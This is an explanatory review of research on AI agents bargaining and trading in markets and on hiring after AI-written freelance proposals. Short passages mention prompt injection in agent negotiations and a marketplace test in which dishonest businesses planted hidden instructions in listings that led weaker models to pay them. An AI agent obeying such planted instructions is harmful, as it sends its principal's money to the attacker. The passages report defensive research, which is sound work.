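Each principal does better with a dominant agent, whatever the other side uses, so both choose one and end up with 35 instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the upgrade from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, choosing dominant agents makes both sides poorer.

The dilemma disappears if two dominant agents reach a deal less than 54% of the time. Each then averages less than 27, so a principal who faces a dominant agent is better off with a warm one, and dominance stops spreading before everyone has adopted it. Vaccaro and colleagues report average effects for each style, which do not settle which of these cases is closer to the truth. But they have published the transcripts, so other researchers could check how often two dominant agents reached a deal.

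Prompt injection would probably turn into a contest over security. Once developers block the attack, the two sides divide the surplus as before, minus the cost of the defences. If nobody blocks it, each side can read the other's limits, so neither has an advantage, but they may see sooner whether a deal is possible.

Careful preparation is the only winning method here that should still help when everyone uses it. Finding the garage in the rental example adds £40 to the total value the tenant and landlord share, without taking it from either of them. If both agents look for such trades, they are more likely to find them. An agent that discloses its analysis also discloses its limits, so the method needs some protection. The winning agent had instructions to keep its analysis hidden.

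### Whether people bid harder against machines

For some time, many AI agents will still bargain with people, who might fight harder against a machine. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) tested this with 1,395 people in the UK, using an all-pay auction. Two players compete for a prize of 100 points by raising their bids in steps of 5. Both pay what they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize, so the loser gets nothing back, as in the contest between job applicants.

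The rules give players a reason to keep bidding too long. Someone who has bid 95 against a bid of 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The other player then faces the same choice. Even when two players take turns and one wins at 50, the winner's 50 and the loser's 45 add up to 95, for a prize worth 100. When the price was averaged over each pair's 30 rounds, the median pair's average was 50, and about one pair in seven averaged more than the prize was worth.

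Ferraz and Houf separated the effect of the opponent from that of its description. Participants faced another person, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained to play well against them. The instructions, which were always true, identified the opponent, gave two equally likely possibilities, or mentioned only "an opponent".

| | Change in the median price, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
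| Told that the opponent was or might be human | +6.7% |
| Told that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8% |
| Told that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3% (not significant) |
| Told that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2% (not significant) |
| Actually faced either AI | −9.3% |

People bid less when they expected a machine that plays optimally, and more when they expected a person. The descriptions of the opponent mainly changed how often players raised their own bid while already ahead, which is a waste unless it persuades the opponent to give up. Players did not have to believe a description for it to affect their bids. At the end, 61% of those told that they definitely faced a human guessed that they had faced an AI.

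Despite the lower prices, both players came out ahead in only 5.1% of pairs with an AI, compared with 14.9% of pairs of people. Some people settled into taking turns winning at low prices, which the AI agents seldom did. Both agents had learned from the play of 206 human pairs. Both players had finished ahead in only 28 of those pairs, so the agents had few examples of cooperation to copy. Ferraz and Houf therefore treat this as a characteristic of the agents they built. The agents also never gave up when they were only one step behind, so a person could beat them only by raising while ahead.

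Everyone in a session read the same description, so other differences between the sessions might explain part of the descriptions' apparent effect. Participants' final earnings also could not fall below zero, so anyone deep in debt could keep bidding without losing more money. And since nobody chose whether to use an AI agent, the experiment measures how hard people compete when using one, not whether they would get one.

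### Offers between people and an AI agent

Bargaining gives people more ways to be tough than bidding does, because they can make a stingy offer or reject one. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, they made a counteroffer. If the first player rejected that, they made a final offer. If the second player rejected the final offer, both players got nothing.

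Each rejection also reduced the value of what was left, to 60% of its previous level for the first player and 40% for the second. An equal split is therefore worth 100 points in total at the first stage, 50 at the second and 26 at the third. The players can lose more points through delay than any change in the split is likely to move from one to the other.

People offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI agent. They accepted 85% of offers below half from people and 86% of those from the AI agent. Because they offered the AI agent less, human first movers earned an average of 56 points against it, compared with 51 against people.

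In a third version, each participant's payment could come from the earnings of an AI agent that had bargained with somebody else. Bargaining hard against the AI agent could therefore cost another participant money. The table gives the outcomes. Its figures for average surplus are estimates that assume equal splits in the late deals.

| | Agreed at the first offer | Agreed later | No deal | Average total surplus |
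|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 88.5% | 3.1% | 8.5% | 89 |
| Person and AI agent | 85.4% | 12.7% | 1.9% | 91 |
| Person and AI agent whose earnings could go to a person | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0% | 95 |

Bargaining with the AI agent failed less often than bargaining between two people, but more of the deals came late, so the total was hardly any higher. Fu and colleagues found no significant difference in how soon the two groups agreed. The gap in failed deals is also weak evidence, because with only 26 participants in each version, a few stubborn people could have produced it.

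People lost points by rejecting some offers. The AI agent nearly always opened by offering 40 points, and a second player who refused could never get more than that, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 at the next stage. People still turned down 14% of its opening offers. They turned down only 2% when the AI agent's earnings could go to another participant, although they didn't offer it significantly more. The instructions told them only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so they had to infer that rejecting an offer could reduce someone else's payment.

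Other recent studies suggest that the terms of a negotiation matter as much as who is bargaining. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and both sides could exchange only structured offers.

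The third version of the Osaka experiment is the most realistic of the three, because AI agents outside the laboratory nearly always bargain on someone's behalf. But in Osaka the agent bargained for a fellow participant. A shopper haggling with a retailer's AI agent may feel much less reluctant to make the retailer lose a sale.

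## Experiments on markets made up of AI agents

In a market, a buyer who dislikes one seller's price can usually try another, so an AI agent has to decide how long to search and whom to deal with, as well as bargain. Its choices also affect people outside its own deals, for example when it buys something another buyer wanted or takes up a seller's time. Researchers have studied such markets using real belongings and simulated restaurants and tradespeople.

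### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a classified-ads market for one week among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Each had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should bargain. A Claude agent with those instructions then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting the employee again.

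Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey, and then exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

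The table shows how Opus users fared compared with Haiku users.

| | Difference with Opus | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

These differences are large for such a small market. The median price was $12, and people averaged between five and six deals in each market. Someone who sold three things and bought three through Haiku did about $15 worse than they would have with Opus. Nobody lost this money, because the one real market did not include Haiku.

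The price differences are transfers between buyers and sellers. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38, so the seller's extra $27 came from the buyer. The extra deals that Opus users made are harder to classify. They are a gain if Opus found trades that Haiku would have missed, but mostly a transfer if Opus users got to the same bargains first. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three, two of which mixed Opus and Haiku, averaged 199. This doesn't suggest that giving everyone a stronger model creates more trade, though a single market is weak evidence.

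Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also asked for much more to begin with. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on sellers' prices, and none on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Dominant agents did get better terms in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition. The two results may not conflict, because the estimate for aggressive buyers in Project Deal has a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, which is larger than the effect of having a better model.

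### Losses that people don't notice

Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, that split could easily be due to chance. Participants also had an advantage over ordinary users, because they could compare what several agents had achieved with the same belongings.

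Customers who don't notice they are getting bad deals won't complain, pay for something better or leave, so suppliers have less reason to improve. These customers also have less reason to buy a stronger agent, which slows defensive escalation and saves them the cost of an upgrade race, but the other side keeps gaining at their expense for as long as they don't notice.

Firms are more likely than households to notice that one model gets better prices than another. A household that makes six deals can't detect a difference of $2.68 per deal when prices vary so much from item to item. A retailer with 10,000 sales can compare two models directly, and at that rate the better one would bring in nearly $27,000 more. If firms do notice first, they will upgrade sooner than their customers, and money will tend to flow from customers to firms.

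Project Deal did not test that situation. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would meet to swap their things, and Anthropic did not set out to make the market competitive. All the agents ran on models from one company. Just under half of those asked said they would pay for a similar service, which suggests they found it useful, but Anthropic's employees may be unusually keen on it.

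### What agents don't know about their principals

One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A second one may be worth little to him, even at a good price. An agent that knows its user only from a short interview can waste surplus this way, however well it bargains.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read in a conversation of about five minutes, and had an agent trade the book for another. They also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings typically agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this good for such a short conversation, but found that the market fell short of the best possible result mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because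 they traded badly.

Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, which relays a Financial Times report, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals liked less so that everyone would get one.

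When a principal's wishes leave several options open, an agent's choice depends on the model it runs on. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models the same 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, without specifying how much the traveller cared about price or quality. GPT-5.4's choices averaged $247 a night, and those of Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini averaged $393. Neither is wrong in itself, since some travellers would pay more for better reviews. But a traveller who sees only the final booking cannot easily tell that another model would have spent, on average, $146 a night less.

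### Magentic Marketplace

Project Deal had few enough participants that an agent could look through most of what was on offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Microsoft, built a larger simulated market. AI agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other. A customer's agent searched the listings, asked businesses about their prices and facilities, received proposals and paid for one.

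Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as a plate of flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22. A customer who pays $10 for it gains $12, but loses the $10 if the restaurant has no live music. Consumer welfare is the sum of customers' gains and losses.

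The strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare when the agents received the three best-matching businesses at the start, but they did worse when they had to write their own search queries and work through pages of results. The leading commercial models still beat a rule of ordering from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, regardless of its amenities.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, says that Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred businesses per customer, but its welfare score still dropped from about 1,700 to 1,350. At that rate, agents for 100 customers would send more than 10,000 messages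 to place 100 orders. The experiment didn't model the burden of answering these messages, so it leaves out the congestion that such agents could cause.

### A race to reply first

Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was smaller in at least one case. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5. These ratios are rough, because nearly all the published shares are multiples of one-fifteenth and each may therefore be based on as few as 15 purchases. Still, the pattern appeared in every model that completed purchases.

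Taking the first proposal does no harm if all the proposals are equally good. If they differ, a slow restaurant with better food or lower prices loses the order before the agent has seen its offer, so restaurants have more reason to invest in speed than in cooking. Suppose two restaurants share a monthly profit of 1,000 equally, and a faster reply system costs 200. If only one buys it and wins 90% of the orders, it makes 700 and its rival makes 100. If both buy it, they share the orders equally again and each makes 300 instead of 500. The restaurants face a prisoner's dilemma, and customers gain only a quicker reply. Bansal and colleagues warn of such a race but did not observe one, because the businesses in their simulation could not adapt.

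The agents seem to struggle more with stopping too soon than with comparing options. When Kireyev showed 28 models all the hotels at once, 23 chose largely on attributes such as price and quality. The other five, all small or old models, nearly always chose the first hotel listed. A marketplace could reduce the problem of stopping too soon by holding proposals until a deadline and delivering them together, which would also remove the advantage of replying slightly faster.

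The models in Magentic Marketplace date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have a similar problem as sellers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent offer one product to several buyers in private conversations, with too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Leading models fixed on the highest early bid and did not look for a buyer who might pay more. Liu and colleagues then trained a model by rewarding it for profit, and it learned to sound out the other buyers first.

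Such training can raise total surplus as well as shift it. If a product costs the seller 50, selling it to a buyer who values it at 80 creates a surplus of 30, while selling it to one who values it at 120 creates 70. The seller may keep nearly all of the increase, and the first buyer gets nothing.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether dishonest businesses could win orders by putting false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Some leading models were almost unaffected, while several weaker ones sent most or all of their payments to the dishonest business. A better agent can therefore protect its principal from a loss without taking anything from an honest seller.

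### When every customer has an agent

Strange Loop Canon's essay *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (2026) describes a simulation of what happens as more customers get agents. The customers need tradespeople for jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer gives different weights to six attributes of a provider, and the quality of a match is the weighted total minus the cost of searching.

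For example, a customer might give craftsmanship a weight of 0.7 and low prices a weight of 0.3. A builder who scores 0.9 on craftsmanship and 0.4 on low prices is worth 0.75 to that customer, and one who scores 0.5 and 0.9 is worth 0.62. A form that asks only about price would recommend the second builder. In the simulation, letting customers describe what they wanted in their own words, with AI working out the weights, produced better matches than a standard form. Most of the improvement came from reading the description well, and follow-up questions added little.

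Other research cited in the essay is mixed on how much AI can help people choose. In an experiment by Manning, Rusak and Horton, people wrote a few paragraphs about the job they wanted and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. Their own choices became less stable as the list grew, while AI rankings based on their descriptions were much less affected. But Annie Liang showed theoretically that when people differ in enough ways, meeting two of them in person works better than searching through any number of AI approximations of them.

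When all the customers had agents, providers received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Theory predicts this kind of congestion when sending a message takes almost no effort.

The size of the drop depends on how providers cope with overload. Providers at first answered 48 of every 100 requests. With five times as many requests, answering the same number would have meant a response rate of nearly 10%. The actual rate of 2% means they answered only about 10 of every 500, so the extra requests reduced the number of replies as well as the share. The essay attributes the difficulty to the computing power needed to reply. If replies took much less computing power, the loss should be smaller.

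Strange Loop Canon then recovered most of the lost welfare by adding money and an exchange where prices reflected how strongly each customer wanted a provider. When a popular plasterer charges more, customers who would be nearly as happy with somebody else stop asking. Agents also have less need to contact everyone. With 100 customers and 100 providers there are 10,000 possible conversations, and doubling both groups raises that to 40,000, but with prices the amount of communication only doubles.

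The remedy suits plastering better than hiring. A plasterer may not mind which customer they work for, but an employer cares a great deal who takes the job, so wages alone cannot match applicants to jobs. The essay makes the same point about marriage and college admissions, where each side has to choose the other.

### Effects on total surplus

The results of the three experiments seem to conflict on whether people are better off when both sides use AI agents. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments differ in what they compare and whose surplus they measure.

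| | Comparison | Whose surplus it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Stronger and weaker agents | Both sides, through prices and number of deals | A shift towards people with the stronger agent, and no clear change in the total |
| Magentic Marketplace | AI agents and simple rules for choosing | Customers only | A gain that shrinks as the options multiply |
| *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* | Different shares of customers with agents | The whole market | A large loss when everyone has an agent, mostly recovered with prices |

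Magentic Marketplace gives the best evidence of a rise in total surplus, although its welfare measure mixes gains with transfers. A customer who finds the same meal for $2 less is better off at the expense of another restaurant, which loses a higher-priced order, whereas finding the right meal instead of the wrong one gains the customer $22 that nobody else loses. The agents that did better than always choosing the cheapest menu can hardly have done so by finding lower prices. They must have found more restaurants with the right amenities, so at least that part of their advantage is a true gain, before subtracting the cost of computing and messages.

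In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, the same ability to search and ask questions lowers total surplus because replies use up a scarce resource. The two simulations are compatible if agents help while businesses can keep up with their questions and do harm once businesses can't. Neither simulation shows when that would happen in a real market.

None of the three has a market of people for comparison. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) makes a partial comparison with a 2011 experiment on human traders. In both, sellers knew what service a customer needed but the customer did not, as in car repairs. Prices were around 5.2 to 5.8 among people but mostly between 2.7 and 4.7 among AI agents, and the AI customers crowded towards a single seller. Human sellers often earned more than their customers, while AI customers earned more than AI sellers in all but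 two of the conditions.

When both sides used AI agents in that market, surplus mostly moved from sellers to buyers, whereas the opposite seemed likely in Zhu and colleagues' one-to-one haggling. Competition may explain the difference, since a buyer's agent that can switch to a cheaper seller doesn't need to bargain well. The human market was consistently more efficient when customers could verify which treatment they had received, but the AI agents' market was not. Efficiency was by far the highest when the sellers' agents were instructed to care about their customers' results, but sellers have little reason to give that instruction.

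## Hiring records before and after AI-written applications

Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire freelancers for short online jobs, has hiring records from before and after applicants began writing with AI. Unlike simulated markets and laboratory tests, these records show choices by employers who had a real job to fill and had to bear the consequences of a bad choice. Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye used them in *Signaling in the Age of AI* to follow the introduction of one AI writing tool over a few months. Galdin and Silbert (2025) used them in *Making Talk Cheap* to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications.

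### The AI Bid Writer

On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a job such as building a website, and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks the replies by a reputation score based mainly on past jobs and reviews. The employer can chat privately with some of the freelancers, which researchers count as a callback, and then hires one freelancer or nobody. Afterwards the two sides rate each other.

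On 19 April 2023, the platform launched the AI Bid Writer without advance notice. With one click, the tool turned the job post and the freelancer's profile into a proposal, which the freelancer could edit or send as it was. Only freelancers on the Plus plan, at $8.95 a month, or higher could use it. The platform did not show employers a freelancer's plan or whether the tool had written a proposal, whereas the evaluators in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues knew when ChatGPT was involved.

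In their version of 13 November 2026, Cui and colleagues use the platform's records of who had access to the tool and who clicked on it. They analyse 5.8 million proposals for about 114,000 jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites, from January to September 2023. About 65% of the freelancers with access tried the tool, and it wrote 17% of all proposals after the launch. Nearly half of those with access used it for fewer than a tenth of their proposals, and about a quarter used it for more than nine-tenths. More than three-quarters of the AI-written proposals were sent within a minute of the click.

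### Effects on the freelancers who had access

Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by comparing the words in each proposal with those in the job post. Their measure, TF-IDF similarity, gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, so sharing the word "scrolling" counts for more than sharing "website". The score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1.

The tailoring score reflects a proposal's vocabulary better than its writer's understanding of the job. One employer wanted a section that scrolled sideways on a WordPress site. A polished AI-written proposal scored 0.354, and a short message ending "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339, although its writer offered to add vertical scrolling instead. A fluent proposal that mentioned nothing specific to the job scored 0.001. Even so, the score predicted hiring before the tool arrived. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher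 than another was about 17% more likely to win the job.

The study uses a difference-in-differences design to separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed that spring. It takes the change in proposals after April among freelancers with access to the tool and subtracts the change among those without. If tailoring rose by 5 points in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimated effect of the tool would be 2 points. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Freelancers with access sent about 19 proposals in each week they were active and the others about 2, but the two groups' proposals were about equally tailored to begin with.

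The main threat to the comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, five weeks before the tool launched. Freelancers who pay for a membership may also be more willing to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT. Cui and colleagues allow for GPT-4 affecting the two groups differently, but they assume that this difference settled within a month. That is debatable, because people kept adopting GPT-4 for much longer. Still, the first-month result for tailoring stays significant even if the groups drifted apart by 38% more than they ever had before the tool's launch.

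Access to the tool raised tailoring by only 0.16 standard deviations, because freelancers with access wrote most of their proposals without it. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who used to write generic proposals improved the most, which narrowed the gap between them and more careful writers.

Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback by 5.2%, from about 7.4% per proposal to 7.8%. But the estimate doubles without the adjustment for GPT-4, and it loses statistical significance under plausible departures from the assumption that the two groups' callback rates would otherwise have followed the same trend. The tool clearly changed what freelancers sent, but the evidence that it got them more callbacks is weak.

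### How employers responded

After the tool launched, tailoring a proposal did less to improve any freelancer's chances. Before the launch, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 0.5 percentage points more likely to get a callback, after allowing for differences between freelancers. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.24 points. Cui and colleagues report this as a 51.8% fall in the correlation between tailoring and callbacks. The link between tailoring and job offers also disappeared.

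Employers turned to freelancers' reputations instead. The correlation between reputation and callbacks rose by 22%, but reputation gained no detectable weight in employers' final choice among the freelancers they had chatted with. Freelancers cannot generate a record of past jobs with one click, so reputation remained informative when proposals did not.

Employers also gave less weight to tailoring in proposals that the tool had not written. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for these proposals, compared with 70% for those the tool wrote. Some of the 36% drop may be due to freelancers who used ChatGPT elsewhere, which the platform could not see. But freelancers who still wrote careful proposals by hand probably benefited less from doing so too, like the good unaided writers in the experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues.

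The link fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before the launch, and by 29% among the others. Experienced employers knew what proposals used to look like, which may have made the change easier to notice.

Even before the AI writing tool, tailoring explained only about 0.03% of the variation in callbacks beyond what a bid's other features explained. This is partly why the share of jobs that employers filled or freelancers completed did not detectably change after its introduction. Average bids and average winning bids also held steady.

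### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert studied a longer period and a narrower set of jobs. Their records cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they received. They had an AI model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score about 1.6 million of the applications on nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood how difficult the job was. The five questions about the particular job counted double, and an application scored zero on those five if it was a near-copy of another by the same freelancer. This method comes closer to measuring understanding than counting shared words does.

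Galdin and Silbert valued tailoring by calculating how much a freelancer would have to lower their bid to improve their chance of getting the job as much as tailoring does. The average bid before ChatGPT was about $149.

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal one standard deviation more tailored | $26 | $15 |
| Reputation one standard deviation higher | $28 | $46 |

Besides distrust of proposals, the growing number of applications may have made reputation more valuable. The platform lists freelancers by reputation, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Employers who read from the top and stop when they get tired will favour people with high scores, even if they trust proposals as much as before. Galdin and Silbert reduce this problem by counting only applications that employers appear to have looked at, but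 their method for identifying these depends partly on the ranking.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers who sent more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers had good reason to value tailoring. By 2024, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating, but the time a freelancer spent on the application still did, nearly as well as before. Careful freelancers were still better hires, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

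Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer got lower tailoring scores from Llama. But Cui and colleagues found that when the same freelancer spent about three more minutes on an AI draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of only 0.44%. People may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing isn't necessarily the cause. If it is, freelancers were adding something that employers value but the tailoring score doesn't measure.

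The rise in applications also suggests that freelancers as a group spent more time competing for each job, even though AI saved time on each proposal. The average time between opening a job post and applying fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Multiplying that time by the number of applications gives roughly 43 minutes of freelancers' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after it. Meanwhile, the share of jobs that employers filled fell by 3%. The calculation is rough, because many applications have no usable times and the two averages cover slightly different periods.

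AI may not account for the whole increase. In the second period, there were 46% more freelancers and 17% fewer jobs, and applications per freelancer were 23% higher. Some freelancers may have joined the platform for reasons unrelated to AI. The platform's monthly limits on proposals did not prevent the increase, though they may have kept it smaller.

The median length of job posts also rose, from 67 words to 113. This is consistent with employers starting to draft posts with AI, but the records do not show whether they did. If the AI drafts were more generic, as in the experiment by Wiles and Horton, a proposal that closely fit a post became weaker evidence of interest in that particular job, whether or not AI wrote the proposal.

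### A simulated market without proposals

The platform has no direct measure of ability, so these comparisons do not show whether employers ended up with less able freelancers. Galdin and Silbert infer ability from the choices freelancers made before ChatGPT. Like Spence, they assume that more able people find it easier to put effort into a signal.

The method first uses a freelancer's bid to infer what doing the job would cost her. Suppose a freelancer who bids $150 has a 1% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.01 percentage points. Asking for another dollar would bring in one cent on average, but it would also cost her an average of 0.01% of her profit from the job. These amounts are equal only if that profit is $100, so if $150 is her best bid, doing the job must cost her $50 in time and missed opportunities.

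The same reasoning applies to effort. If another minute on the proposal would raise her chance by 0.1 percentage points, that minute is worth ten cents to her. If she stops there, another minute must cost her about ten cents. Someone who stops much sooner, when another minute would still be worth more than ten cents, must find the effort more costly, and the model rates that person as less able. Galdin and Silbert then work out the average ability behind each proposal score and use employers' choices to estimate how much they would pay for ability.

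By these estimates, employers valued one standard deviation of ability at $52. Reputation, country and time of application together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Proposals were fairly informative, and their scores had a 0.55 correlation with ability. More able freelancers also tended to need somewhat higher pay.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with no proposals. Freelancers could compete only on price, and employers could judge them only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The table breaks these changes down by the freelancer's cost of doing the job.

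| | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

Able freelancers who need high pay lose the most, because they cannot justify their price without a proposal. The 39% increase starts from a very low base, since employers had little reason to hire people who were both expensive and not very able.

More competition on price lowers average wages by 5%, from about $108 a job to $103. Freelancers' total surplus falls by 4%, even though they no longer spend any time writing. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1%, because they pay lower wages but hire less able people. Total surplus falls by 1%. Losing the signal therefore mainly transfers surplus away from able freelancers, with a small net loss. Because employers' surplus barely changes, they have little reason of their own to pay for a replacement signal.

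The inferred ability is the weakest part of this argument. An excellent programmer with plenty of other work might put little effort into proposals, and the model would assign that person a lower ability. Galdin and Silbert adjust for differences in how quickly people write, and their estimates do predict five-star ratings, which is somewhat reassuring. The model also implies that more than a quarter of freelancers would pay to get a job. Galdin and Silbert explain this by the value of building a reputation for later jobs, which the model leaves out. The employers in the simulation cannot respond by setting a test or asking a probing question in the chat, so the result probably overstates the effect once employers have had time to adapt.

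### A few months of records and a complete loss

Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring or wages, while Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicts a fall in both. The results are compatible because they describe different situations. Cui and colleagues observed the first five months of a tool that wrote about one in six proposals, when the link between tailoring and callbacks was still about half as strong as before, whereas the simulation removed the signal entirely.

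In the simulation, even a complete loss lowers the share of jobs filled only from 40.9% to 40.2%. Most of the predicted harm is in who gets the work. Completion rates don't measure this well either, because a completed job can still disappoint the employer.

In Galdin and Silbert's records, the average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after it, slightly less than the 5% fall in wages in the simulation. But the average of all bids fell by a similar percentage, and each job had more than twice as many applicants, which would push prices down even if employers trusted every proposal. The fall is therefore consistent with the simulation but doesn't confirm it.

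### Newcomers without a reputation

Ashlagi and colleagues' model of screening predicts that a shift from proposals to reputation will hurt people who have no reputation yet. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers hire freelancers with no previous jobs on the platform 6.7% less often, and those with high reputations 2.2% more often.

Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that able newcomers lose an important way to compete with well-reviewed freelancers when a careful proposal no longer sets them apart. Galdin and Silbert divided freelancers into 14 groups by region and by how soon they found the job post. In every group, newcomers had higher average ability than freelancers with high reputations. Ability here means only the part that shows in a proposal, and employers valued reputation separately, so this does not make newcomers better hires overall.

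The records from after ChatGPT's release don't show whether newcomers have suffered. Newcomers' share of applications rose from 13% to 21%, and their share of the applications that employers appear to have looked at rose from 8% to 15%, so employers had not stopped reading newcomers' applications. Neither study reports the most important figure, which is how often employers hired newcomers after the release.

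In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. This would let newcomers prove themselves through work instead of written applications, but an employer with 60 applications would still have to decide whom to try.

### Records from Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied Upwork, another large freelancing platform, over a much longer period. They followed 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used each freelancer's profile and hourly rate to predict how many contracts that person would win in a quarter, and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. They then compared work that AI can do more of with work it can do less of, before and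 after the release of ChatGPT.

Freelancers' profiles became less important to clients in job categories where AI could do more of the work. In the most exposed categories, the profile's importance fell by 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and a strong profile brought in less extra work than before. These changes grew over the period.

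This may be compatible with the rise of reputation on Freelancer.com. The 7.8% combines reputation with freelancers' self-descriptions and qualifications, so reputation could have become more important than the other two even as the total fell. AI may also have changed the work as well as the applications. If AI lets an average copywriter deliver nearly the same text as a good one, a client loses little by hiring the cheaper of the two, and information about who is better is worth less. Siddiq and Zhang favour this explanation, which they call commoditisation. It would be bad for skilled freelancers but good for clients, whereas clients would be worse off if they still needed skill and could not find it.

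Siddiq and Zhang could not see proposals, so they cannot separate the two explanations directly. They took most of the profile information from a single date in March 2026, although they reconstructed reputation quarter by quarter. They also included only freelancers who had won a contract in 2022, so their results don't cover people who joined after ChatGPT's release.

### From freelance coding to ordinary hiring

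A freelancer can undercut a rival by $20, but a company filling an ordinary job usually advertises a salary or a range and does not hire whoever asks for least. The fall in pay that protected employers in Galdin and Silbert's simulation would therefore come slowly, if at all. Employers would bear more of the loss from weaker hires and so have more reason than Freelancer.com's clients to pay for better screening.

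Ordinary applicants have no shared public score from previous employers, so making letters less informative could do more damage than it does on Freelancer.com. Cui and colleagues also point out that Freelancer.com limits proposals to 6 a month for free members and 100 on the Plus plan, while most jobseekers face no such limit. A model by Abbas Nejad and colleagues suggests that less informative letters could make matching less efficient for entry-level jobs at Dutch firms.

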